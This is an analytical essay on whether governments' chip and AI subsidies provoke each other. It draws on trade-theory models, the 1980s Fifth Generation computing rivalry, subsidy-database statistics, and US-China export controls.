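In 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer published an argument for subsidising a national champion, a domestic company that the government backs against foreign competitors. The argument holds even if the government does not fear the other country.

Take one company in each of two countries. They make the same product and sell all of it in a third country, so the only national interest at stake is profit. Each decides how much to produce, and the price falls by 1 for every extra unit that either sells. The margin between the demand intercept (the price at which nobody would buy) and the cost of making one unit is 12. If the first company produces x, the second produces y, and the first government pays a subsidy of s per unit, the first company earns:

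*profit = (12 − x − y + s) × x*

The output that maximises this is x = (12 + s − y) ÷ 2. The second company, with a subsidy of r, chooses y = (12 + r − x) ÷ 2 in the same way. Solving the two together gives:

*x = (12 + 2s − r) ÷ 3  and  y = (12 + 2r − s) ÷ 3*

The price then exceeds the cost by (12 − s − r) ÷ 3. A country's gain is its company's profit minus the subsidy, and since the subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, this comes to output times the amount by which price exceeds cost:

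*first country's gain = (12 − s − r) × (12 + 2s − r) ÷ 9*

For any given r, this is largest when s = 3 − r/4. If the second government pays nothing, the first government's best subsidy is 3. If both governments follow this rule, each pays 2.4.

| | Subsidies | Outputs | Price above cost | National gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither subsidises** | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| **Only the first does** | 3 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
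| **Both do** | 2.4 and 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 and 11.5 |

Without the subsidy, the first company could have announced that it would produce 6 units, but its competitor would not have believed it, because the company does best by producing 4 when its competitor produces 4. The subsidy makes the larger output worthwhile, so the competitor produces less. Brander (1995) stresses in *Strategic Trade Policy* that the government must commit to the subsidy first, because one that might disappear would not deter the competitor.

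This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by subsidising whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If the other government pays nothing, subsidising raises a country's gain from 16 to 18. If the other government pays 2.4, subsidising raises it from about 10.2 to 11.5. So both subsidise, and each gains 11.5 instead of the 16 it would have gained if neither had. Buyers in the third country benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

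Under the rule s = 3 − r/4, a government should spend less on subsidies when its rival spends more, which makes the model hard to use as an explanation of an arms race. The model explains why both governments subsidise, but each would do so even if the other did not, and each spends slightly less because of the other's programme.

In an industry with room for only one producer, a subsidy can even keep the other side out. Spencer and Brander (2008), in *strategic trade policy*, imagine an aircraft that would earn Boeing or Airbus 50 if only one of them entered the market, but lose each of them 5 if both did. Europe promises Airbus 6 if it enters. Airbus then makes money whatever Boeing does, so Boeing stays out, and Europe gains 50 after paying for the subsidy. If the United States promised Boeing the same, both companies would enter and each country would lose 5. In a market like this, the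 first country to subsidize gains and its rival does better not to follow, which is roughly the opposite of matching.

*Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) presents a model in which one government's research subsidy increases the other's incentive to pay one. The model covers products that become more valuable as more people use them, such as a type of chip for which many programmers already write software. The country where the products are sold can also tax the foreign company's sales. Both countries can end up better off than with no intervention if the network effect is strong and the two products differ enough, but the competition wastes more than it creates if the effect is weak or the products are close substitutes. American and Chinese AI models that do much the same work seem closer to the wasteful case.

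### Objections to the profit argument

The argument depends on how companies compete. Eaton and Grossman showed in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986) that it generally reverses if companies compete by setting prices. A subsidised company cuts its price, its competitor follows, and both earn less. The government would do better to tax its own company's exports, which pushes both prices up. The original argument seems to fit memory-chip makers better, since they must decide on capacity years ahead, while the reverse seems to fit companies that sell access to similar AI models.

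But most public money for chips goes to factories and research rather than exports. Spencer and Brander, in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, had already applied the profit argument to research subsidies. Leahy and Neary (2001), in *Robust rules for industrial policy in open economies*, found that the case for investment subsidies still holds when companies compete on price, as long as the companies are alike and demand takes a simple form. A company that invests in lowering its costs will charge less, so its competitor has less to gain from investing. But Leahy and Neary doubt that the best subsidy would be large.

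Even a small subsidy may not be worthwhile after counting the cost of raising taxes. Brander cites estimates that each dollar of public money costs the economy between $1.17 and $1.56. At $1.17, the best one-sided subsidy in the example falls from 3 to about 1, and above roughly $1.33 the government should not subsidise at all.

The profit argument also justifies larger subsidies for stronger companies. If the first company's costs were higher by 4, the best subsidy would be 1 instead of 3. The subsidy helps because the competitor cuts its output, which keeps up the price of every unit the company sells, and a weak company sells fewer units. Yet Washington has given its largest chip award to Intel, which is behind TSMC, and Beijing supports SMIC, which is further behind. A government interested only in profits would not obviously choose either company, but one that fears losing access to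 foreign chips has a much better reason to support them.

Subsidizing one industry can also hurt others at home. Brander describes work by Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman in which several high-technology industries share a limited supply of scientists, so a subsidy to one takes scientists from the rest. Foreign scientists ease the shortage, and Brander cites a study in which research subsidies benefit a country because they attract engineers from abroad. The country that loses those engineers would have a reason to respond, even if it did not care about the sales.

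Some of a government's spending will help its rival. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, the numbers that training adjusts, so an American start-up can download a model that Chinese investors paid to train. Leahy and Neary allow for such spillovers. In their simplest case, if more than half of each company's cost savings pass to the other, investment by one raises the profits of both, and each invests more when the other does. Spending still leads to more spending, but does little harm to either side. If the learning runs mostly one way, the country that learns more may do best to tax its own company's investment and rely on the foreign leader's.

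Another spillover is that subsidised components lower costs for foreign manufacturers. Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimate how the subsidies of 2015 to 2023 would change world trade in the long run. The cheaper components reduce the losses of China's competitors but don't eliminate them. With every country's subsidies included, American and European electronics exports fall by up to 7%. China's subsidies alone raise its exports in strategic sectors, which include electronics and pharmaceuticals, by about 12%, while American or European subsidies alone raise the subsidiser's exports in those sectors by around 2%. World welfare falls. These simulations leave out tax breaks, but they suggest that the loss of business is large enough for a government to notice.

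### Allies and rivals

Japan has little reason to fear a chip factory in Arizona. In Richardson's equations, k, which measures how strongly one state's spending responds to another's, should therefore be close to zero between allies. It could even be negative if one ally relies on the other's factories and spends less on its own. An American programme is likely to lead China to spend more but have little effect on spending in Japan and Europe.

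Under the profit argument, a state has the same reason to respond to an ally's subsidies as to a rival's. The standard example is competition between Airbus and Boeing, and Spencer and Brander note that they use "strategic" to describe companies that must take account of each other, not in a military sense. American subsidies for Micron could take memory-chip sales from SK Hynix and Samsung, which would give South Korea a reason to subsidise too. If allies respond to each other's subsidies as readily as rivals do, profit is probably the better explanation.

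A cut in the rival's spending would also help to tell the two models apart. In the first Richardson example, a state whose rival stopped spending altogether would cut its own budget from 20 to 10. In the Brander-Spencer example, the state would raise its subsidy from 2.4 to 3, because there would be more business to win.

Who owns the subsidised company also matters. A government seeking profits would prefer a company with domestic shareholders, yet one of the largest American chip grants went to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Spencer and Brander allow that a country can gain from a foreign company through wages and taxes, but fear of losing the factories in Taiwan seems a more natural explanation for the grant.

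### What AI adds

A government may think it has to respond sooner in AI than in other industries because a lead could compound. A better model can help its developers write code and plan experiments for the next one. A chipmaker's lead also compounds, but more slowly, because companies that produce more chips learn to produce them more cheaply. In the simulations by Rotunno and colleagues, removing such economies of scale would cut China's export gain in strategic sectors by about half.

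Compounding does not always make the rival spend more. According to Smith, Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that technologies with increasing returns need a different model from Richardson's. Spending may settle at one of several levels, some high and some low. Because the leader's advantage grows, a state that is far behind has a reason to look for a different weapon. A small American lead in AI might therefore make China spend more on frontier models, while a very large lead might push it towards cheaper ways of limiting what the United States could do with its own models.

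Governments also have to guess how advanced their rival's AI is. They can count factories and published models, but a developer can keep its best system secret. Suppose that both states in the first Richardson example overestimate the other's level by 50%. Their reaction to the real level is then 0.75 instead of 0.5, and they settle at 40 each instead of 20. If each thought the other's level was twice what it was, they would never settle. A modest tendency to overestimate a rival can therefore raise spending more than a real grievance does, and paying for better intelligence about the rival might save a good deal of money on chips.

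Fear of being cut off depends much less on what the rival spends than on who controls the chokepoints. A country that buys its advanced chips abroad might build its own factories even if the seller's government had never subsidised anything. In Richardson's equations, this fear belongs in g, the part of spending that does not depend on the rival's level. It can still start a reaction, as the increase from 10 to 20 did. It also gives a country a reason to protect itself against being cut off by its friends, as India and Japan seem to be doing with public AI computing.

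### A model that combines these motives

Clancy and Naugle combine several of these motives in one system-dynamics model, a diagram of how quantities such as chips, electricity and skilled workers affect one another over time. They compare AI to air power. A country that flies foreign aircraft, or flies from a borrowed carrier, has only as much air power as its suppliers allow. They therefore propose measuring a country's AI sovereignty by the share of its computing power and frontier models that it controls itself.

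In the diagram, shortages drive growth. As demand for AI rises, a country runs short of chips or electricity and invests to close the gap. Some inputs take much longer to add than others, and demand shrinks if it goes unmet for too long. Buying from abroad postpones this limit on growth, but foreign suppliers could cut the country off.

In the diagram, each side can damage the other's resources as well as add to its own. Richardson's equations have no term for such damage, but the threat is already real. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026. Attacks give a government a reason to build spare capacity in case it loses some, and its rival may well see that capacity as a further threat.

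The diagram has no numbers, so it cannot show whether two such countries would settle down, as they do when k is 0.5, or race, as they do when k is 1.1. It also treats each country more or less as a single investor, although private companies pay for most AI computing and respond to customers as well as governments. Its most useful addition to Richardson's model is probably the physical limits. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve that flattens as electricity, water and skilled staff run out. In Richardson's terms, fatigue would rise steeply near the limit and stop even the runaway race, though possibly at a very high level of spending.

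## Do governments in fact answer each other's programmes?

### The Fifth Generation and the programmes that followed

The closest earlier case is the competition over computers and chips in the 1980s. In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry, MITI, invited foreign researchers to Tokyo and described a "fifth generation" of computers that would understand speech, translate between languages and draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Work began in April 1982. Within two years the United States, Britain and the European Community had started programmes in the same field, and an American chip programme followed in 1987.

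| | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|
| **Fifth Generation** (Japan, 1982–92) | About 54 billion yen of public money, or roughly $400 million | Working parallel computers and software for logical reasoning, but no successful product |
| **MCC** (United States, 1982) | Fees from member companies, over $50 million a year | Research on software, chip packaging and AI |
| **Alvey** (Britain, 1983) | £200 million from the government, £150 million from industry | Trained researchers and new ties between universities and companies, but few products |
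| **Strategic Computing** (United States, 1983–93) | About $1 billion from the Pentagon | Advances in parallel computing and speech recognition; a driverless vehicle that the army did not adopt |
| **ESPRIT** (European Community, from 1984) | 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for the first five years, half of it public | Shared standards and joint research across borders, but no European competitor to IBM |
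| **SEMATECH** (United States, 1987) | About $100 million a year from the Pentagon until 1996, matched by companies | Better chipmaking equipment and closer work with its suppliers |

Britain's programme is the clearest response to Japan's. *Computers of tomorrow* (1986), an article in the electronics magazine *Elektor*, reports that John Alvey of British Telecom led a government inquiry into how Britain should respond to the Japanese project. The inquiry came after the Tokyo announcement and before the funding.

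The American motives were more mixed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Congress that Japan threatened the American lead in computing. But DARPA's managers wanted a large computing programme anyway, and they promised a driverless army vehicle, an electronic co-pilot for fighter aircraft and a battle-planning aid for aircraft carriers. These systems would have been useful in a war with the Soviet Union and had little to do with Japanese competition. Japan may have affected the size and timing of Strategic Computing more than whether it existed. MCC was a private consortium, so it is evidence that companies reacted to Japan, though Congress helped in 1984 by relaxing competition law for joint research.

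ESPRIT is the weakest case. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun bringing together the heads of Europe's large electronics companies before the Tokyo conference. They were at least as worried about IBM as about Japan.

Politicians and their advisers watched foreign programmes closely. *Information Technology R&D* (1985), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, covered the Japanese, French, British and European programmes. Some Americans in the field welcomed the Japanese projects because they drew attention to their own work, so their warnings about Japan are weak evidence.

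A race would have required Japan to respond to the foreign programmes in turn, but it did not. Early reports had suggested that the Fifth Generation would cost about $850 million, with industry matching the government's money. The companies never contributed their half, and MITI did not make up the difference, even after Washington announced a larger programme. In terms of Richardson's equations, the spending did not spiral because Japan hardly reacted to the governments that were reacting to it.

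### Chips, SEMATECH and the 1986 agreement

The rivalry over chips did more damage. In the late 1970s MITI helped pay for a joint research project on advanced chips, and by the mid-1980s Japanese companies sold most of the world's memory chips. Intel, which had pioneered them, left the business in 1985. American companies accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling abroad below a fair price.

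In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement in which Japan promised to stop dumping chips and to monitor its companies' prices in other countries. A side letter recorded the expectation that foreign companies would have 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping to the agreement and put 100% tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers and power tools. The European Community complained that the agreement made chips more expensive for its own companies, and a GATT panel largely agreed in 1988.

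The agreement put no limit on research subsidies, and SEMATECH began a year after it. In February 1987, a panel of Pentagon advisers had warned that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips and called this unacceptable. National security therefore entered the argument, even though Japan was an ally with American troops on its soil. The worry was about relying on a foreign supplier, not about fighting Japan, and it could have arisen without any Japanese subsidy.

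The rivalry faded without a settlement on subsidies. Foreign companies reached their 20% share of the Japanese market at the end of 1992, around when American chipmakers regained their overall lead. South Korean companies, which had gained from the higher prices, then took over much of the memory business. MITI ended the main Fifth Generation project in 1992 and gave its software away. By then ordinary workstations were so fast that the project's specialised machines were in little demand.

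The other governments' next steps are a rough test of whether they had been reacting to Japan. Strategic Computing wound down by 1993 and SEMATECH gave up federal money in 1996, which is consistent with a reaction. But the Cold War had also ended, which alone could explain a cut in Pentagon research. ESPRIT continued until 1998. Britain reduced its funding while Japan still looked strong. *The Scientist*'s "U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project" reported a proposal for $800 million of further research and $700 million of applications, with the government paying more than half of the research and about a quarter of the applications. Ministers chose a much smaller programme for domestic reasons.

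These countries were all either the United States or its allies. The 1980s therefore show that governments will answer a foreign technology programme when the main stake is commercial, as the profit argument predicts. They give little guidance on how strongly two military rivals would react.

### How the New Industrial Policy Observatory counts

Historians can read the papers behind six programmes, but tens of thousands of subsidies are too many to study that way. For these, most researchers now rely on the New Industrial Policy Observatory (NIPO), which the International Monetary Fund and Global Trade Alert, a Swiss monitoring group, launched with data from January 2023. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 52,000 measures in 75 countries since 2009. Governments introduced 2.5 times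 as many in 2025 as in an average year before the pandemic.

Staff at Global Trade Alert look for official announcements of changes that treat domestic companies differently from foreign ones and are likely to affect trade or investment. They record each announcement as one entry, with its date, the type of policy and the products it covers. They identify the products by six-digit customs codes, of which there are roughly 5,200. NIPO then keeps an entry if the government gave one of several motives, such as national security or climate, or if the measure covers a product on a list of strategic goods.

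Nobody had recorded the motives for measures taken before 2023, so Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, inferred them with a language model trained on the 2023 entries. On entries that people had already labelled, at least 80% of the motives the model assigned were correct, and it found between 75% and 93% of the measures that had each motive. That is accurate enough to show broad trends. A more serious problem is that the historical data do not include amounts of money, so a $50,000 grant and an $8 billion grant each count as one measure.

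The choice of sources also affects which countries appear active. Most of the database's records of Chinese subsidies come from companies' own disclosures. According to Evenett and colleagues, an earlier study that left them out did not rank China among the ten heaviest users of industrial policy.

### How often one subsidy follows another

The best-known figure comes from Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*. When China, the European Union or the United States subsidised a product between 2021 and 2023, there was on average a 73.8% chance that another of the three would subsidise the same product within a year. The average gives equal weight to six pairs, which differ a good deal:

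| Who subsidised first | China followed | The EU followed | The US followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | – | 93% | 82% |
| **European Union** | 66% | – | 72% |
| **United States** | 55% | 74% | – |

The average for the United States and China following each other is about 69%, against 73% for the United States and the European Union, which are allies. The lowest figure of all is for China following the United States. If fear of a military rival were the main reason, the United States and China should have followed each other most reliably. The pattern looks more like competition for business than an arms race, if the governments were reacting to each other at all.

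*Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) extends the analysis back to 2009 and finds that the three economies increasingly subsidised products soon after a foreign government had done so. From 2009 to 2016, between a third and two-thirds of their subsidies came within twelve months after a foreign subsidy for the same product, depending on the pair of economies. The shares rose in 2017–19, during the first US–China tariff conflict, and often exceeded 60–80% after 2020. They were highest when China or the United States had moved first.

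These percentages measure something slightly different from the 73.8%. Evenett and colleagues start with a subsidy and check whether another government followed it, while Martín Espejo starts with the later subsidy and checks whether it could have been a response to an earlier one. If China made one grant for a product and the United States then made ten, Martín Espejo's method would count all ten as following, although perhaps no more than one or two of them were replies.

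Public debt did not obviously limit the subsidies. Martín Espejo finds that they multiplied in all three economies while debts grew, and concludes that politics, more than money, will limit the spending. In Richardson's terms, the fatigue has been weak so far. But most of these subsidies are small next to a national budget, so debt was unlikely to stop them.

### Tariffs, export restrictions and the choice of industries

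Governments can also answer a subsidy by keeping the subsidised goods out. By 2023–24, for several pairs among the three economies, more than half of new import barriers came within a year of the targeted country subsidising the same product. Martín Espejo thinks large economies do this more because their own markets are big enough to support a protected industry.

Tariffs have followed subsidies in a pattern that looks like rivalry, but the tariff wars between the United States and China could also explain it. Martín Espejo (2025), in *The Architecture of Defensive Responses*, found that China raised tariffs within two years on the products covered by 42% of American subsidies, but only 16% of European ones. American tariffs followed 44% of Chinese subsidies and 31% of European ones. The data run from 2017 to 2025 and include two tariff wars, in which the two countries taxed most of their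 trade with each other. Chinese tariffs in those years were mainly a reply to American tariffs, so they would have followed American subsidies for the same goods even if Beijing had ignored the subsidies.

Export restrictions have become harder to reverse. About half of those that the three economies introduced before 2020 were still in force a year later. For recent American and Chinese restrictions, the share is above 80–90%. (The next section covers the American chip controls, the most important of these for AI.) Subsidies almost always last at least a year, because governments set them up as multi-year programmes. In Richardson's equations, a state can reduce its arms as easily as it adds them, but industrial policy does not seem to work that way. If a government adds a programme when its rival does but keeps it when the rival stops, spending will tend to rise even if each reaction is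 mild.

The three economies have also come to support the same industries. In Martín Espejo's April 2026 briefing, a subsidy counts as strategic if it covers at least one advanced-technology product or one with military uses. Between 2009–16 and 2025–26, the strategic share of subsidies rose from 85% to 98% in China, from 33% to 76% in the United States and from 50% to 70% in the European Union.

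This measure counts a subsidy as strategic if it covers even one listed product, so it overstates the share of subsidy money that is strategic. Rotunno and colleagues use a narrower list of advanced products and estimate the value of the subsidies. They find that Chinese support for strategic sectors grew more than three times as much between 2015 and 2023 as support for other industries, while American and European support was still weighted towards sectors such as farming and minerals. However, they leave out tax credits, including the largest American chip subsidy, and infer the amounts partly from the number of measures. The convergence in chips is probably real, but nobody has good figures for how much of the subsidy money has shifted.

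Even if governments' programmes really did converge, that would be weak evidence that they were reacting to each other. After 2020 every large economy had its own reasons to want chips and batteries. Other governments may have followed China because it spent heavily on these industries early, or they may all have acted on the same forecasts.

### Reaction or coincidence?

In *Carbon Copies?*, a study of low-carbon goods that used the same method, Evenett and Martín Espejo (2024) raise the possibility that the sequences are coincidences and ask what evidence would support that. One way to test this is to calculate how many sequences would occur by chance alone.

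Suppose a government supports a given product at random moments, on average *r* times a year, and pays no attention to other countries. The chance that it will do so at least once in the year after a foreign subsidy is:

*chance = 1 − e^(−r)*

With r = 1.35 this is 74%, the same as the average that Evenett and colleagues found. An ordinary government could reach that rate by announcing 500 subsidies a year, each covering 14 products, and spreading them evenly over the 5,200 codes. Real governments concentrate their subsidies on a few industries, so the rate could be far higher for products such as chips and batteries.

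The same formula can account for the increase after 2020. Martín Espejo counts about 1,100 selective measures a year before 2020 and about 1,900 a year in 2022–24. If half of all subsidies followed a foreign one by chance at the earlier rate, about 70% would at the later rate. A range of one-third to two-thirds would become 50% to 85%, which is close to what he finds. Governments may have adopted more measures because they were reacting to each other, but the share of subsidies that follow a foreign one adds little evidence for this beyond the rise in the total number of measures.

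The timing is a little more informative. China followed 37% of American subsidies within six months. At a constant random rate, that share would reach about 60% after a year and 84% after two. It actually reached 55% and 60%, so China's subsidies were concentrated soon after the American ones. This could mean that China was responding quickly. But the same pattern would appear if China subsidised some products constantly and others never, because the first group would produce matches almost immediately and the second would produce none. The two-year figure may also be low because the data stop in December 2023.

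Six months is very little time for a government to design a subsidy. Strategic Computing came two years after the Tokyo announcement and a year and a half after the Fifth Generation began. Members of Congress introduced the first version of the American chip subsidies in June 2020, President Biden signed them into law in August 2022, and the Commerce Department did not finalise Intel's grant until November 2024. A Chinese subsidy in the summer of 2024 could not have caused that grant, but a count based only on dates would include it as a follow-on subsidy. Counting the subsidies that follow within twelve months therefore includes many awards that officials had already decided on and misses slow responses like those of the 1980s.

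Dates are even less reliable for China. Evenett and colleagues warn that the Chinese company data fluctuate with the annual reporting cycle, and exclude them from their search for when industrial policy accelerated. If a subsidy is recorded when the company reports it, the data may not show which government acted first.

Governments also respond to the same events. Every advanced economy in the historical data used subsidies in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and carmakers everywhere ran short of chips soon afterwards. Jakubik and colleagues found that in the first two months of the 2026 war in the Middle East, governments attributed at least 305 measures to it, including bans on energy and fertiliser exports. Many of these will have covered the same products within weeks of each other, and could be counted as replies in a tally of sequences.

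Domestic politics matters too. In the 2023 data, Evenett and colleagues found that governments facing an election used more industrial policy. Governments also favoured industries that were already strong exporters, which may have had more influence over them.

Responses in AI are also hard to identify because customs codes cover physical goods, not AI models. NIPO records some support for computing and digital services, but the sequences match only goods, so they could not show China's stake in DeepSeek as a response. The chip codes are also too coarse. The six-digit code for processors covers both an Nvidia AI chip and the controller in a washing machine, so a US subsidy for the first and a Chinese subsidy for the second would count as a match.

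The database can miss likely reactions for the same reason. In February 2025, three weeks after the White House hosted the announcement of Stargate, the European Commission announced €20 billion for very large AI data centres. It had been working on smaller AI centres for a year, but the size and timing of the new plan suggest that Stargate influenced it. Stargate was a private plan without federal money, so there was no American subsidy in the database to pair with the European one.

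### Studies that come closer to a test

The most careful attempt to remove these problems is in the 2025 paper by Evenett and colleagues. They explain the change in a country's measures for a product in a given year with an equation of this form:

*change in measures = country-year effect + product-year effect + country-product effect + β × other countries' measures the year before + other factors*

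The country-year effect controls for anything that changes a government's behaviour across all products, such as an election. The product-year effect controls for anything that affects one product in every country, such as a chip shortage, and the country-product effect controls for a government's lasting preference for an industry. If β is still positive, governments add more measures for a product when its large exporters already have many.

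For the six-year periods up to 2014–20, β was negative. It rose to about 0.16 in 2015–21 and 0.45 in 2017–23, which Evenett and colleagues read as a sign of renewed tit-for-tat. But when they split the data at 2020 and estimated the effect separately for rich and poorer countries, β after 2020 was close to zero and statistically insignificant for both groups. For measures that governments justified by national security or secure supplies, β was positive in both periods but a third as large after 2020 as before. For parts and materials, which include chips, the effect disappeared after 2020. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that retaliation became more important after 2020.

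There is also a problem with what β can measure. The variable for other countries' measures is an average weighted by exports, leaving out the country in question. If *s* is that country's share of world exports of the product, some algebra gives:

*others' average = world average + s ÷ (1 − s) × (world average − own measures)*

The world average is the same for every country in a given year, so the product-year effect absorbs it. The remaining variation depends on the country's own export share, s, and its own measures. The multiplier s ÷ (1 − s) is about 0.01 for a country with 1% of world exports and 0.67 for one with 40%, so the estimate of β rests mostly on large exporters. A positive value may mean only that large exporters with few measures of their own were catching up. The product-year effect removes the effect of a worldwide chip shortage, but it also removes most of the effect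 of a Chinese subsidy, because both reach every other country in the same year.

Lin and Zhu (2025), in *Geopoliticized Industrial Policy*, study the United States and China using about 2.4 million yearly records of large American firms from 2010 to 2021. About 0.35% of the records showed a federal subsidy. Firms in industries that China had chosen for its "Made in China 2025" plan had about 65% higher odds of getting one, after allowing for firm size and American strength in the industry. Firms in areas that faced more Chinese imports were also slightly more likely to get one, but defence suppliers had no clear advantage.

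Political connections mattered more than the Chinese plan. Past lobbying on Democratic bills was associated with about 80% higher odds of a subsidy, and past lobbying on Republican bills with more than double the odds. The comparison also does not show that Washington was responding to Beijing. Both governments might favour aircraft and new medicines because those industries are promising. China published its plan in 2015, midway through the period, so a stronger test would be whether the targeted industries' advantage grew after that year.

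The best evidence that governments react to each other's programmes concerns tariffs. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO*, matched the subsidies that Chinese companies received to foreign investigations of their exports. They compared more and less subsidised companies, including those within the same investigation, which rules out many factors that could affect both subsidies and tariffs. For each extra percentage point of subsidy relative to output, the average company's expected tariff was 0.16 percentage points higher. Among companies that applied for their own rate and got one, the increase was about 2 points. The tariffs cancelled roughly a quarter of the revenue growth that the subsidies would otherwise have brought.

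That is a real reaction to subsidies with an obvious mechanism, since trade law lets governments offset foreign subsidies with duties once they show harm to their own industry. But the company data end in 2016, and a tariff is not a matching subsidy. A government that can shut out subsidised goods may have less need to spend its own money.

Sometimes a government writes its reaction to foreign subsidies into its rules, so no statistics are needed to detect it. In March 2023 the European Commission allowed member states, within limits, to match the subsidy a company could get outside Europe if its project might otherwise go there. Germany used the rule to offer the battery maker Northvolt €902 million for a factory that might have gone to the United States, an ally whose Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered generous support.

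The evidence that governments answer each other's programmes is weaker for chips. Martín Espejo lists the European Chips Act among the European responses to the Inflation Reduction Act, but the Commission had proposed it in February 2022, six months before President Biden signed the American law. The Chips Act could have been a response to the chip subsidies then before Congress, or to the shortage of chips in European car factories.

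A convincing test of whether AI subsidies provoke more subsidies would need the size of each programme and the date when officials decided on it, and would have to separate AI chips and data centres from everything else under the same codes. Most importantly, it would need a change in one government's spending that had nothing to do with its rival. In November 2023, for example, Germany's constitutional court struck out €60 billion of borrowing authority for a fund that was to pay for chip factories, on grounds of budget law. A researcher could compare what other governments then did for chips with what they did for products the ruling did not affect. A similar surprise in the American or Chinese budget would be even more useful, but no published study appears to have used one to measure how either government's spending on AI or chips responds to the other's.

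## How do chip export controls and chip subsidies affect each other?

An export control is a legal limit on selling a product or technology to a particular country or buyer. A government that leads in chips can use export controls to slow its rival and subsidies to help its own companies advance. The United States and China have used both for years, and each new control has changed what the next subsidy could achieve.

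### From Made in China 2025 to the Huawei listing

China's subsidies came before most of the American controls. In May 2015, eight months after setting up the Big Fund, Beijing issued Made in China 2025, a plan for ten industries that included chips. The plan described Chinese manufacturing as large but not strong, and too dependent on foreign core technologies. It aimed to make 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. Washington had recently stopped Intel from selling processors to four Chinese supercomputer centres, which it linked to nuclear weapons work, but nearly every Chinese company could still buy the best American chips.

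In March 2018 the US Trade Representative cited the plan at length in the report that justified President Trump's tariffs on China. A month later the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. Trump let it resume business that summer, but the ban had shown Chinese companies that relied on American chips that the US could cut them off too.

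On May 16, 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may supply only with a licence. The department cited charges that Huawei had violated sanctions on Iran, and said the company's activities harmed American national security or foreign policy. Its reasons did not include AI or Chinese subsidies. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to foreign factories that used American tools. TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September, and Huawei had to turn to SMIC.

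Bloomberg reported in March 2018, before the ZTE ban and the Huawei listing, that officials were raising up to 200 billion yuan for the second phase of the Big Fund. It began in October 2019 with 204.1 billion. The Huawei listing probably had less effect on the fund than on what Chinese companies bought. They had preferred American parts, but now had a good reason to keep a Chinese supplier as well.

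### The CHIPS Act and the October 2022 controls

Under the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022, a company that accepts a grant may not significantly expand advanced chip manufacturing in China for ten years. The Commerce Department's final rule, from September 2023, caps a recipient's capacity increases at 5% for an advanced plant in China and 10% for a plant there that makes older chips. If a company breaks the limits, the department can reclaim the whole grant. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that none of the money should help China get ahead.

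The condition mattered most to Samsung and TSMC, which already had large plants in China. The United States has no general power to tell a South Korean or Taiwanese company where to build, so in effect it paid them to accept a limit on expanding in China. The grant is worth less to a company than its face value because the company gives up that expansion.

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips. The department said that China used advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target was advanced AI and that chips were only a means of reaching it.

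Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In Richardson's equations, spending grows without limit when each state wants to outspend the other by some proportion. Sullivan's goal is even more open-ended, because no lead would be enough.

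Nvidia soon designed chips for China that stayed just under the limits, mainly by slowing the connections between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these, the H800. The department restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which does much less arithmetic but has fast memory. On December 2, 2024, the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines. This time it openly said that one of its aims was to slow the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry. The Big Fund subsidizes that industry, so the new controls were meant to reduce what Chinese subsidies could buy.

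### Beijing's answers

Beijing registered the third phase of the Big Fund in May 2024. It gave no detailed public justification, but the six state banks that supplied a third of the capital told their shareholders they were acting on the state's decisions about developing the chip industry. This phase is a more plausible reaction to the controls than the second, since the plan for it became public only in September 2023. But the first two phases came in 2014 and 2019, so a third was due around 2024 anyway. The third phase was 69% larger than the second, which was 47% larger than the first. The controls may explain some of that extra growth, but three phases are too few to tell how much.

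China's mineral controls are a clearer reaction. From August 2023, exporters needed licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and military electronics. The commerce ministry said this would protect national security and was not aimed at any country. On December 3, 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the ministry banned exports of both metals to the United States and accused Washington of abusing export controls.

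In April 2025, two days after Trump announced broad new tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. In October it added more rare earths to the list and extended the rules to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as Washington had done with chips. Chinese officials were to decide case by case whether to allow sales for advanced chipmaking and for AI with military potential. Beijing again cited national security. A month later both governments suspended their newest controls for a year as part of a trade truce.

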